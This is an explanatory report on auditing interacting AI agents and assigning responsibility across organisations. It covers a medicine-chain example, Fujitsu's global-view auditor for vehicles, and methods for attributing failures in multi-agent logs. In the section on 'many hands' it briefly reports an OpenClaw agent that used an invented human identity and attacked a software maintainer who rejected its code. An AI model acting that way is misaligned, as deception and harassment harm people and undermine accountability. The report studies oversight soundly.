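# Auditing several interacting AI systems at once and assigning responsibility across organisations

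## What it means to audit several AI systems at once

An audit is a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation of a process, system or organisation, usually against a standard set beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) applies this definition, drawn from fields such as finance and health, to artificial intelligence. Its example is an audit of a single system, COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica examined the algorithm and found racial bias.

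Auditing several AI systems at once differs from auditing one because the fault may not lie in any single system. The auditor collects records from every component (every AI model, agent or tool that took part in a task) and compares them. An agent here is an AI system that plans, acts through tools and reacts to the results over several steps. Whoever compares the records, whether a person, a public body or a program, is called a global-view auditor, a name that comes from Fujitsu's auditor for vehicles that report different things. The work becomes harder when the components belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, expect this to become more common as companies, their suppliers and their customers all deploy agents.

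### One patient and three companies

An opinion article in Observer imagines a chain of AI agents a few years from now. One agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a pharmacy's agent checks and dispenses it, and the patient receives the wrong medicine. The example involves five companies, but three are enough to show the difficulty of assigning responsibility.

Suppose a patient with a sore throat gives a diagnostic agent access to her health records. The agent identifies a bacterial infection and writes a note that mentions her penicillin allergy. It then sends the prescribing agent a form with the diagnosis, her age and her weight, but leaves the allergy field blank. The prescribing agent treats the blank as "no allergy" and chooses amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The pharmacy agent checks the dose, sees no allergy on the prescription and releases the medicine.

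| Company | What its log contains | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The health records, the note with the allergy, the form as it left | How the prescribing agent interpreted the blank field |
| Prescribing | The form as it arrived, the choice of amoxicillin, the dose | The note, and whether the blank meant "none" or "not entered" |
| Pharmacy | The prescription as it arrived, the dose check, the release | The reasons for the prescription and any trace of the allergy |

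Each log shows an agent that acted reasonably on the input it had, and each company could audit its own agent and honestly pass it. The diagnostic agent did not pass the allergy on to the prescribing agent, so the pharmacy agent had no conflict to detect. Reid and colleagues list this pattern among the communication failures between agents, where a sender omits something important and the receiver makes a wrong assumption instead of asking.

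Handoffs are missing from logs because each company logs only its own software. Nobody records the interface in between, which may drop a field when it converts one format into another. The separate logs also don't refer to one another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which agents A, B and C each write to their own database and nothing links A's decision to the input that B received. The meaning of the blank field is even harder to recover, because both agents relied on an assumption about it that neither recorded.

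Better logging would solve part of this problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an agent should log whenever another agent gives it a task: identifiers for the whole workflow, the task and its parent task, the verified identities of the calling and receiving agents, the permissions in use, the time and the outcome. With those fields an auditor could put the three logs in order, but would still not find the allergy, because no field records the content of the message.

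Even when every agent involved in an action has valid credentials, there may be no way to trace the action back to the human who authorised the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the worrying case, and cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. This is one survey, and the paper hedges on whether the sample is representative. But the survey asked organisations about their own agents, and tracing actions through three companies can hardly be easier.

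*Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing logs as a normal feature of deployment and tests a method that uses signals in the text itself to identify which agent produced each passage. It attributed 82 to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) correctly across the settings tested. When all agent identifiers were removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21 and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for competing methods. Even perfect attribution would establish only which agent wrote each passage, which nobody disputes in the medicine chain.

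### Detecting, attributing and allocating

An auditor who obtained all three logs could put them to three uses, which people often run together under the word "accountability".

Detection means noticing a danger that arises between components, preferably before it does harm. An auditor that sees both the diagnostic note and the prescription can raise an alarm as soon as penicillin appears as an allergy in one and a treatment in the other. The alarm is equally useful whether the diagnostic agent left the allergy field blank, an interface deleted the entry or the prescribing agent overlooked it. Some dangers can't be detected from one patient's records alone. If the allergy field arrives blank for one patient in fifty, the pattern may only become visible across several clinics, and Reid and colleagues point out that a company can miss it even when it has full visibility into its own agents.

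Attribution means working out which components, and which of their steps, caused the outcome. The auditor works from the trace, the ordered record of what the components received, did and passed on during the task. A common method is the counterfactual test, in which the auditor asks whether the outcome would have changed if one step had been different. In the medicine chain, the patient would have been safe if the diagnostic agent had filled in the field, if the prescribing agent had asked about the blank, or if the pharmacy agent had refused to treat a blank as an all-clear. Reid and colleagues add that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behaviour comes from the interaction and no agent shows it in isolation.

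Allocation means deciding which people or organisations must answer for the outcome, and a trace is not enough to decide this. Two chains can have identical traces but different contracts. One contract might oblige the diagnostic company to complete every field, while the other might oblige the prescribing company to confirm allergies before it prescribes. The causes would be the same in both chains, but a different company would be in breach of its contract. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes to allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. A trace is good evidence of contribution but patchy evidence of control, and it contains very little about what a company's managers knew or could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

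So success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. An alarm that two records contradict each other does not show where the contradiction came from. A complete causal account produced weeks later is too late to help the patient, and it does not settle whose duty it was to check. Responsibility can even be allocated without attribution, since a contract can make one company liable for the whole chain whichever step went wrong. The patient then has someone to compensate her, but the fault remains and could harm the next patient.

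### Four senses of "responsible"

Much of the confusion about allocating responsibility comes from the ambiguity of the word "responsible". *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four meanings of the sentence "actor A is responsible for occurrence O".

Causal responsibility means only that A was a cause of O, not that A was the main cause or at fault. The suggested criterion is the NESS condition, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The blank field, the prescribing agent's assumption and the pharmacy agent's assumption, together with the background facts, were sufficient for the harm. If any one of the three had been missing, the rest of the set would not have been sufficient, so all three agents are causes.

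The NESS condition also works in a case where the simple counterfactual test fails. Suppose that two laboratory agents had each sent the pharmacy a false all-clear, and that either one was enough to release the medicine. If only one message had been corrected, the medicine would still have been released, so the counterfactual test counts neither message as a cause. Under NESS both are causes, because each completes a sufficient set that does not include the other.

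Role responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. On this account, an AI system can have tasks but no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. The pharmacy agent has the task of checking prescriptions, and the pharmacy company has whatever duty of care the law places on pharmacies. Porter and colleagues add criteria for assigning a role well: the role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. The medicine chain probably fails on clarity, since nobody had the job of finding out what a blank allergy field meant. If the pharmacy also employs a pharmacist to approve the agent's decisions, and hundreds of decisions arrive every hour, the chain fails on achievability too.

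Liability means exposure to a legal sanction, which may be punishment or compensation. For negligence, the most common route in English-speaking legal systems, the injured person must show that a party owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The prescribing company would be liable for negligence if a reasonable prescriber would have asked about the blank. The patient normally has no claim based on a promise the diagnostic company made to the prescribing company, because she is not a party to their contract. Other routes include strict liability for defective products, and European and American law differ on how these routes apply when several companies supply the parts.

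Moral responsibility has two layers, attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone who helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. That person is also morally accountable, and so deserves blame, if they fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. A manager at the prescribing company who released the agent despite having seen complaints about blank fields meets both sets of conditions. An engineer who had good reason to believe that the form never arrived incomplete meets neither, even though the engineer's code helped cause the outcome.

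The four senses of responsibility depend on one another. Being a cause is necessary for liability in negligence and for moral attributability, and a legal duty is necessary for liability, but neither is sufficient. Porter and colleagues therefore examine the causes first, then the roles, and then liability and blame. Investigators who skip the intermediate steps tend to assign responsibility to the nearest person, whom some writers call a "liability sink". When an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. In the medicine chain, the obvious candidate for a liability sink is the pharmacist who handed over the box.

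### The problem of many hands

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, named "many hands" as one of four barriers to holding anyone to account for what computers do. The others were the habit of excusing errors as inevitable bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. She argued that, with many hands involved, the most conspicuous and immediate cause of a mishap is often far from where people made the decisions behind it. The pharmacy's release of the amoxicillin is the conspicuous cause here, but the decision that mattered may have been the diagnostic company's choice, at a product meeting a year earlier, to make the allergy field optional.

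*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes the four levels of her analysis and what machine learning adds to them. Inside a company, nobody makes all the development decisions; separate groups build separate modules, some of which come from outside; finished systems depend on other systems; and hardware may be at fault as well as code. Machine learning adds the people who define the problem, choose the data, train the model, select a version of it and monitor it in use. It also makes the problem recursive, because a developer often starts from a model that another company has trained, which is also the work of many hands. The prescribing company may not know much more about its own agent's model than the patient does.

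*Position is Power* (2025) observes that every organisation in a supply chain can also add its own system prompt, a standing instruction that shapes how a model behaves, often without the others knowing. The paper connects this to an "accountability horizon", the limit of how far along the chain any one actor can see. Companies adapt to this limit, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research in which each actor takes responsibility for the components it directly controls and may ignore harm elsewhere, so nobody is responsible for the handoffs.

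Researchers disagree about how much it would help to keep better records. Cooper and colleagues describe tracing harm through models trained by others as a technical challenge that can be addressed. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) object that this literature treats every failure of accountability as an obstacle to remove, when some arrangements contain no actor who could be held accountable. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 expert interviews, applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can run, and found 17 of the 20 conditions the questions ask about. In the incident they examined, an OpenClaw agent using an invented human identity had attacked a software maintainer who rejected its code, and nobody could identify the agent's operator.

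The objection holds for that case, though a single test by the people who wrote the questions does not show how common such cases are. It applies much less to the medicine chain, where the three companies can be identified and located, have duties, and could have kept the kind of evidence that is missing. Nguyen and colleagues also say that accountability is impossible only under the current arrangement. A rule that every agent must have an identifiable operator would change that arrangement, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

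### What an organisational boundary changes

The problem of many hands also arises inside a single company, but an auditor there can usually read every log and interview every engineer. Six things change when the people involved work for different organisations.

- Access to records stops at the boundary. The pharmacy can read its own log, but it has no right to the diagnostic note unless a contract, a regulator or a court provides one.
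- Shared identifiers are missing, because each company numbers patients, tasks and agents in its own way. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that organisations keep separate signed logs and exchange only the public keys with which each can verify the other's agents.
- Trust in the records becomes an issue, since the company that holds a log may also be the one with a reason to change it. A digital signature commits the company to one version, but as Reid and colleagues note, it does not prove that the recorded action took place.
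- Confidentiality pulls against disclosure, both for the patient's data and for trade secrets. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* names commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason why knowledge of risks stays with each supplier and does not reach the user.
- Incentives to blame others are strong, and Observer's writer considers them a bigger obstacle than the engineering, because a record of the handoff is also a record of who was at fault. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) likewise counts the avoidance of liability and the outsourcing of risk among the forces that decide whether injured people obtain redress.
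- Authority to intervene is divided, so an auditor who detects the contradiction in time may have no power to stop the pharmacy agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the job of keeping audit trails coherent across organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes tasks among agents, and three independent companies may have no such operator.

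## Fujitsu's auditor for vehicles that report different things

In the medicine chain, nobody could read all three logs in time to stop the pharmacy. *Putting Accountability of AI Systems into Practice* (San Miguel, Naseer and Inakoshi, 2020) describes a program that could intervene in time on a road, because it collects what every nearby vehicle perceives and sends the vehicles orders. The three researchers, from Fujitsu Laboratories of Europe, call it the Global-view Accountability Framework. Their three-page paper accompanied a demonstration at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The framework is meant to prevent accidents and to help motor insurers assess claims when accidents still happen.

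The framework needs several systems that report on the same thing, such as the position of one pedestrian. It compares their reports and treats a difference as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. The researchers described the workflow and the arithmetic more fully in a patent application, *Method and System for Reconciling Values of a Feature* (San Miguel Gonzalez, Naseer Butt and Inakoshi, 2021).

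### One car's report, from the road to the insurer

The demonstration simulates a junction with four cars, a van and a pedestrian who wants to cross the main road. Car 1 detects the pedestrian at coordinates (400, 400), but the true position is (600, 400).

Car 1's report goes first to the Information Collector, which converts all the reports to one format and checks that they describe the same place and moment. The Conflict Auditor then arranges them in a table with a row for each vehicle and a column for each feature, such as the pedestrian's horizontal position. If nothing has changed since the previous reports, the process ends there. Here the position column contains 650 from the van, 400 from car 1 and 600 from car 3, so the Conflict Auditor looks up each vehicle's confidence score for this feature and combines the three values into one estimate, which Fujitsu calls "global information".

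The GI (global information) Activator compares the estimate with each report and sends an order to every vehicle whose report differs. An order names a component, gives an instruction such as "stop" or "update", and supplies a replacement value. Car 1 would have to replace its own detector's output with the estimate, which might make it brake or change lane. Vehicles that detected nothing also receive the estimate. The framework is car 2's only source of information about the pedestrian, because cars 1 and 4 block its view.

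The Confidence Score Generator then raises or lowers car 1's score for this feature. The Historical Data Store keeps the original report, the estimate, the order and the new score. After a crash, an insurer can retrieve all of this through the Report Generator. If the driver has authorised it, the framework can also write the driver's accident statement and send it to the insurer.

### Why the estimate is 550 when the pedestrian is at 600

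The estimate is a weighted mean, and each vehicle's weight is its confidence score, typically a number between 0 and 1. The patent application gives the formula as

GI = Σ (csₖ × valueₖ) / (m − Σ (1 − csₖ))

where m is the number of vehicles that report the feature, csₖ is the score of vehicle k and valueₖ is the value it reports. The second sum covers only vehicles with a score other than 1. The denominator looks complicated, but it is simply the sum of all the scores.

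Every vehicle starts with a score of 1, so the first estimate is the ordinary mean, (650 + 400 + 600) / 3 = 550.

| Vehicle | Reported position | Distance from the estimate (550) | Distance from the truth (600) | Confidence score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 650 | 100 | 50 | Falls |
| Car 1 | 400 | 150 | 200 | Falls |
| Car 3 | 600 | 50 | 0 | Stays the same or rises slightly |

The scores change in the right direction here, since the only vehicle with a correct report is also the closest to the estimate. The estimate itself is less useful because it helps only Car 1, whose error shrinks from 200 to 50. The van's error stays at 50 but moves to the other side of the pedestrian, and Car 3, which had the right position, now receives a wrong one.

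San Miguel and colleagues acknowledge the wrong estimate and attribute it to the lack of history. Their explanation is reasonable for this example. If car 1's score later fell to 0.4 while the other two stayed at 1, the same three reports would give (650 + 160 + 600) / 2.4 = 587.5, which is much closer to the truth.

The patent application also describes a more elaborate method. It draws triangles between the positions of the vehicles, keeps those that contain the pedestrian or come close, calculates an estimate for each triangle and averages the results. In its worked example, which uses a different set of reports, most of the cars place the pedestrian at 600, one with a score of 0.4 reports 400, and the average is 575. No car reported 575, so the GI Activator may switch off the relevant components in every car, and all of them would have to stop using their own perception. If the calculation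 leaves out the triangles that involve the low-scoring car, the estimate is 600 and, according to the application, the GI Activator switches off only that car's components.

### When two vehicles make the same mistake

If the van in the original example also reports 400, the mean of 400, 400 and 600 is about 467. The two wrong vehicles are 67 away from the mean and car 3 is 133 away, so car 3 now loses credit even though it is still correct.

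The patent application defines the score as a weighted sum of three parts: the vehicle's history, whether it agrees with the majority, and how close its value is to the others. All three count against car 3, because it is outside the majority, its value is far from the others, and the loss goes into its history for next time. If its score falls to 0.4, the same reports will produce an estimate of (400 + 400 + 240) / 2.4, or about 433. This is further from the truth than the previous estimate, and the estimate approaches 400 as car 3's score approaches zero.

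Agreement is good evidence only when the vehicles' errors are independent. If three vehicles are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, at least two are wrong together in 2.8% of cases, and they outvote the third only if they are wrong in the same way. If two of them run the same perception software and always fail together in the same way, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, so the third vehicle's vote adds no protection. Vehicles can easily share an error because they use the same supplier's detector or face the same low sun.

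The medicine chain has the same weakness. In a majority vote, the prescribing and pharmacy agents would have overruled the allergy note two to one, even though both relied on the same blank field.

San Miguel and colleagues' general reply to such failures is that the scores will come to reflect each vehicle's trustworthiness after several rounds. That should work for a single vehicle with a faulty sensor, because the others will repeatedly outvote it. It does not work for a shared error. The patent application gives past reports, estimates and scores as examples of historical data, and none of these is an independent measurement of where anything was. A vehicle's score therefore reflects how often it agreed with the others, so a vehicle that was right when the others were wrong will score badly.

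Two ideas in Fujitsu's documents could reduce the problem. The paper mentions that roadside cameras and traffic lights could also send reports. A fixed camera is less likely than a second car of the same model to share a car's error, although the framework would still have to give the camera's report enough weight. The patent application also allows extra weight for reports of danger, such as a report that an object is a person and not a vehicle. The application's main example of a disagreement about classification doesn't use this option. Systems A and B detect a car, system C detects a pedestrian, and the GI Activator orders C to stop its classifier and accept "car". If C was right, the framework has switched off the only component that recognised a person. Extra weight for "person" could prevent this, but it would also lead to more false alarms.

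### What the insurer still has to decide

San Miguel and colleagues describe the framework as decision support for insurers and leave the final decision on responsibility to them. They are right to do so, because the records show that car 1 got the pedestrian's position wrong, but not whether the accident would have happened anyway or whether anyone had a duty to find the fault earlier.

The records would still be valuable to insurers, who now reconstruct accidents slowly from customers' claims, repair bills and police reports. With the framework, they could look up what each car was doing and perceiving at any moment. But a busy claims assessor might treat a low confidence score as a sign of fault, and in the example with the shared error, the lowest score belongs to the only vehicle that was right. The Historical Data Store keeps the original reports, so an assessor who learns from the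 police where the pedestrian stood could discover the mistake, but only if they had a reason to check.

The framework can also help cause an accident. If car 3 hits the pedestrian because the framework ordered it to replace 600 with 550, that order belongs in the trace alongside the errors of the van and car 1. *Method and system for reconciling values of a feature* (2025), a US patent granted in June 2025, makes intervention part of the invention. The first claim of the original application covered sending the estimate to a system that disagreed. The granted version adds that this system must control the movement or position of something like a vehicle, robot or drone, and that the estimate must lead to a change in that movement or position. An auditor that changes how the vehicles it audits move is hardly independent, and this one would also keep the record of its own wrong orders.

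This is harder when the vehicles come from different manufacturers. Each manufacturer would have to let an outside program switch off parts of its cars, and would presumably want to know who pays when the program is wrong. The patent doesn't specify who would run the program, though it suggests using an independent computer or a server that already communicates with the vehicles. The design also assumes that each vehicle honestly reports what it perceived, and the confidence scores can reveal a false report only if it disagrees with the others.

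The evidence that the framework prevents accidents is thin. San Miguel and colleagues tested it in a simulator where they could choose the speed and direction of vehicles and pedestrians, and they planned a real-world trial. They don't report how often the framework prevented a collision or compare it with vehicles that act alone. The accident in their demonstration still happens, and they describe it as one that the framework may be unable to avoid. They did show that one program can collect conflicting reports, correct some of them and keep a record that an insurer could use. They also call the framework a first attempt to put into practice the European Commission expert group's definition of accountability, which includes redress. However, they use "redress" mostly to mean correcting a vehicle's data rather than compensating an injured pedestrian.

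### From one prototype to a general design pattern

The idea spread beyond vehicles through CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) collected "patterns", the software engineering term for reusable solutions to common problems. They reviewed 205 academic works and 69 items from companies, governments and other practitioners. One of the patterns is the global-view auditor, for which they cite only the Fujitsu paper.

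CSIRO's *Global View Auditor*, the catalogue's web page on the pattern, applies it more broadly than the prototype does, to several components inside one AI system as well as to several systems. The benefits it lists are accountability that takes in the different perceptions of every system or component involved, and traceability, because the auditor collects information from all of them. The only drawback it lists is that conflicting information from many places takes longer to process. That delay matters on a road, where a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second. The page omits a more serious drawback, which is that the auditor can overrule the one correct component.

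CSIRO also claims more for the auditor than Fujitsu did. According to CSIRO's pattern page, the auditor may identify liability after an accident, whereas San Miguel and colleagues said only that it would supply information to the people who decide liability. An architect who builds a system from the pattern page alone could easily expect the software to determine who is liable.

CSIRO makes a useful addition by linking the auditor to a recorder modelled on the black box in aircraft. An earlier pattern collection, *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022), suggests building the auditor on top of such recorders. CSIRO's *RAI Black Box* describes a recorder that continuously stores sensor data, the system's internal status and decisions, the actions of the system and its human operator, and the effects, all with times and locations. This would fill a gap in the Fujitsu design. If car 3 saw the pedestrian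 in the right place and still failed to brake, comparing the cars' perceptions would not reveal the fault, but a recording of car 3's decisions might.

The recorder also has drawbacks. It may collect sensitive data, and designers must choose what to record and where to store it, such as in the cloud or in a blockchain log that resists later changes. When the recorders belong to different manufacturers, the companies must make those choices compatible before anyone can compare the recorded data.

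Each pattern page ends with "known uses", which Lu and colleagues found in the reviewed literature and through an additional manual search. The page on the global-view auditor lists three, which offer little support for comparing several systems.

- FG-AI4H was a focus group on AI for health set up by two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization. ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health* describes its platform for assessing and benchmarking health AI tools. In trial audits, ITU reports, groups of experts learned to check the technical, clinical and regulatory requirements of their own tool. Another ITU document applies the audit framework to three tasks: the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, Alzheimer's disease and leukaemia. These are separate evaluations of separate tools, which never took part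 in the same event.
- Seclea, according to CSIRO, provides audit tools that identify the decisions and behaviour of AI models. That one-line description doesn't mention a comparison between systems.
- NVIDIA's entry is a method for testing a trained model before anyone deploys it. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, check whether a model meets a requirement, such as accuracy above 95%, when one property of the input varies. For face recognition, that property could be the angle of the face to the camera. The method examines one model, and there is no accident to investigate.

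The two more fully documented uses are therefore audits of single systems, and nothing in the description of the remaining one suggests it is different. The catalogue is better evidence that the idea appealed to researchers than that anyone had put it into practice. Lu and colleagues still planned to validate their patterns in industrial projects.

Two other patterns in the catalogue are closer to established engineering. One runs identical components side by side and accepts a result only when they agree. Lu and colleagues cite the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which have redundant braking, steering and positioning systems. The other pattern gives the same task to different models. Identical components protect against a random hardware failure but repeat any mistake in their shared design, so different models protect better against the error that affected car 3. Both patterns can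 also refer disagreements to a human operator, which avoids sending every vehicle an average that none of them reported. Unlike an auditor of mixed traffic, Waymo can compare the components of its own cars without asking another company for access.

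## Finding the agent at fault from a full transcript

A company that runs a whole team of agents can read everything they did, as Waymo can with its own cars. It has one complete trace, and nobody disputes that the trace is genuine. An auditor can hardly expect easier conditions, but still has to find the agent and the step that caused the task to fail.

Engineers usually find the agent at fault by reading the logs themselves. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving the job to a language model. The paper defined the fault to look for and introduced a test set, Who&When, which much of the later work uses.

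### The decisive error

The definition assumes that agents take turns, so exactly one of them acts at each step. Let τ be the trace of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that one action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps change accordingly. This gives a new trace, τ(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if the correction turns failure into success:

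Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors. They form a set, C(τ), and the root cause is the earliest of them:

(i*, t*) = the pair (i, t) in C(τ) with the smallest t

Suppose a family asks a team of agents what a museum visit will cost for two adults and a child. Adults pay €15 and children €5, so the right answer is €35, but the team answers €29.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step rescue the run? |
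|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the prices but misspells the museum's name | No, the search engine finds the right museum anyway |
| 2 | Web agent | Opens last year's page and reports €12 and €5 | Yes, the total would be €35 |
| 3 | Planner | Passes the prices to the calculator | There is no mistake to correct |
| 4 | Calculator | Adds 12 + 12 + 5 and gets 29 | There is no mistake to correct |
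| 5 | Checker | Approves €29 without looking at the museum's site | Yes, it would find the new price and correct the total |

Here C(τ) contains the web agent at step 2, which is the root cause, and the checker at step 5. Researchers score the agent and the step separately. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is the coarser measure because an agent may act many times, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step.

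The definition is inexact about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this would make even the misspelling decisive, since a run in which every later step is correct will succeed. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the rest of the run follow from the correction, and the table uses their reading. The difference matters less in practice because the labels in Who&When come from experts who read the logs and judged what would have happened.

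### Three ways of asking a language model

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs by 127 systems on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two public tests for AI assistants. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, one for each question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and some have as many as 130 steps.

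Three experts labelled each log with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason. This took 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until everyone agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways.

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
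- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

The all-at-once judge was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy on average, and the step-by-step judge was best at naming the step, with 14.2%. The all-at-once judge found the right step in only about 9% of cases, which is worse than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing.

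These weaknesses follow from how each judge reads the log. A model that reads a long log all at once tends to miss the detail that would identify the step at fault. A model that reads step by step has to judge each step before it sees the consequences, so in the museum example it might stop at the misspelled name, a real but harmless mistake. All three methods did worse on longer logs, and their step accuracy fell close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

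Combining two methods helped a little on the Magentic-One logs. The all-at-once judge chose an agent, and the step-by-step method then searched only that agent's actions. This raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used almost nine times as many tokens as the all-at-once judge alone. Reasoning models did not help much either. OpenAI's o1 reached 13.8% on these logs with the step-by-step method, and DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o on three of four measures.

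The judges were more useful for finding patterns. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the agent most often at fault. An engineer can use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but it isn't enough to decide who caused a particular accident, because the overall tally can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

Newer models alone have improved the results only modestly. In *ReCast* (2026), step-by-step judges built on Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11% to 32%, depending on the model and the group of logs. None of these is among the most powerful models of 2026, so a stronger one might do better. The larger gains so far have come from giving the model a procedure to follow.

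### Building a causal graph from the log

A log lists events in the order they happened, but the calculator's step 4 depends on the web agent's step 2, not on everything else before it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to recover these dependencies in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. Their method, CHIEF, uses a language model throughout.

1. The model divides the log into subtasks, such as "find the prices" and "calculate the total". It receives two worked examples from similar tasks as a guide, and checks its division against the log.
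2. For each agent in each subtask, it extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
3. It links subtasks, agents and steps that depend on one another, which produces the causal graph.
4. For each subtask, it writes down what success would have looked like: the goal, the preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for accepting the result.
5. It works backwards from the last subtask and marks those that missed their criteria. Within these it looks for suspect agents, and then for suspect steps.
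6. It screens the suspects. A step that received good input and produced bad output is a root cause. If the input was already bad, the search moves upstream, and if a later step repaired the error, the suspect is cleared.

In the museum example, the total of €29 would fail its criteria. The calculator added correctly but received a wrong price, so the search would move back to the web agent.

The screening also has a rule for agents that keep trying without making progress. If the planner keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated error messages, the planner is at fault. If the planner tries sensible alternatives and the agent carrying them out still fails, that agent is at fault.

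The graph alone is not enough. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the graph without steps 4 to 6, step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs rose from 5% to 19%, but agent accuracy fell from 50% to 38%. The complete method reached 29% step accuracy and 78% agent accuracy. They suggest that a dense graph overloads a model that has no instructions for searching it.

CHIEF may also have an advantage in these tests because its worked examples come from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same collections that supplied the test questions. Wang and colleagues exclude the question being examined from the examples, but a company may have no similar collection of solved examples for the work its own agents do.

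### Following the error as it spreads

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how one invented fact, misrouted message or wrong tool call can set off a cascade that hides its origin. CHIEF deals with this mainly at the end, when it screens its suspects, whereas Liao and colleagues reconstruct how the error spread before choosing suspects.

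The EMFA method begins where the failure became visible. It derives the requirements for a good answer from the question alone, finds the final answer in the last five steps and compares the two. If the run stopped without an answer, EMFA starts from the last step. It then divides the log into subtasks and records which steps produced and used each piece of information.

Next, EMFA traces these links backwards from the final answer and discards the steps that did not contribute to it. A language model goes through the remaining steps in order and notes where an error enters, where an agent passes it on or changes it, and where somebody corrects it. In the museum example, the wrong price would enter at step 2, and steps 3 and 4 would only pass it on. Separately, the model looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress, because these may leave no wrong information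 to trace.

Each of the two searches can name up to two suspects. For each suspect, the model then judges whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure. If several repairs would have worked, EMFA applies preset rules, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. Nobody reruns the system with the repairs, so the model's counterfactual judgments are untested.

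Both searches improve step accuracy. The full method scored 33% on the Magentic-One logs and 50% on the CaptainAgent logs. Accuracy fell to 2% and 13% without the tracing of spread, and to 31% and 33% without the search for loops.

### Testing a stated hypothesis

In *VerifyMAS*, Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) look for the error first and then for the agent responsible. They argue that a judge who examines one agent at a time will miss errors that appear only between agents, such as two steps that contradict each other. The medicine chain has an error of this kind.

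VerifyMAS turns each error type on a list into a hypothesis that names no agent, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements in the trajectory." A language model reads the full transcript and decides whether the transcript supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The third option keeps the model from blaming an agent on weak evidence. The model names the responsible agent, or several agents if they share the error, only when the transcript supports the hypothesis. The output lists the agents with their errors but doesn't identify the decisive step.

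The hypothesis about which agent was at fault is still checked only by reading the transcript. DoVer, which *Dittany* (2026) describes among related work, intervenes in the system and runs it again to see whether the suspected cause was real. This provides stronger evidence but requires a working copy of the system, which an outside auditor may not have.

### How good the results of 2026 are

CHIEF and EMFA used the same logs as the 2025 judges, so their results are the easiest to compare. The highest scores come from a different test set, TracerTraj, on which *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialised model. The model represents each step and each agent numerically, combines information from before and after, and calculates how likely each is to be at fault.

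| Method | Test set and conditions | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judges of 2025 | Who&When, average with and without the correct answer | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Causal graph (CHIEF) | Magentic-One logs, without the correct answer | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Causal graph (CHIEF) | CaptainAgent logs, without the correct answer | 68.8% | 45.6% |
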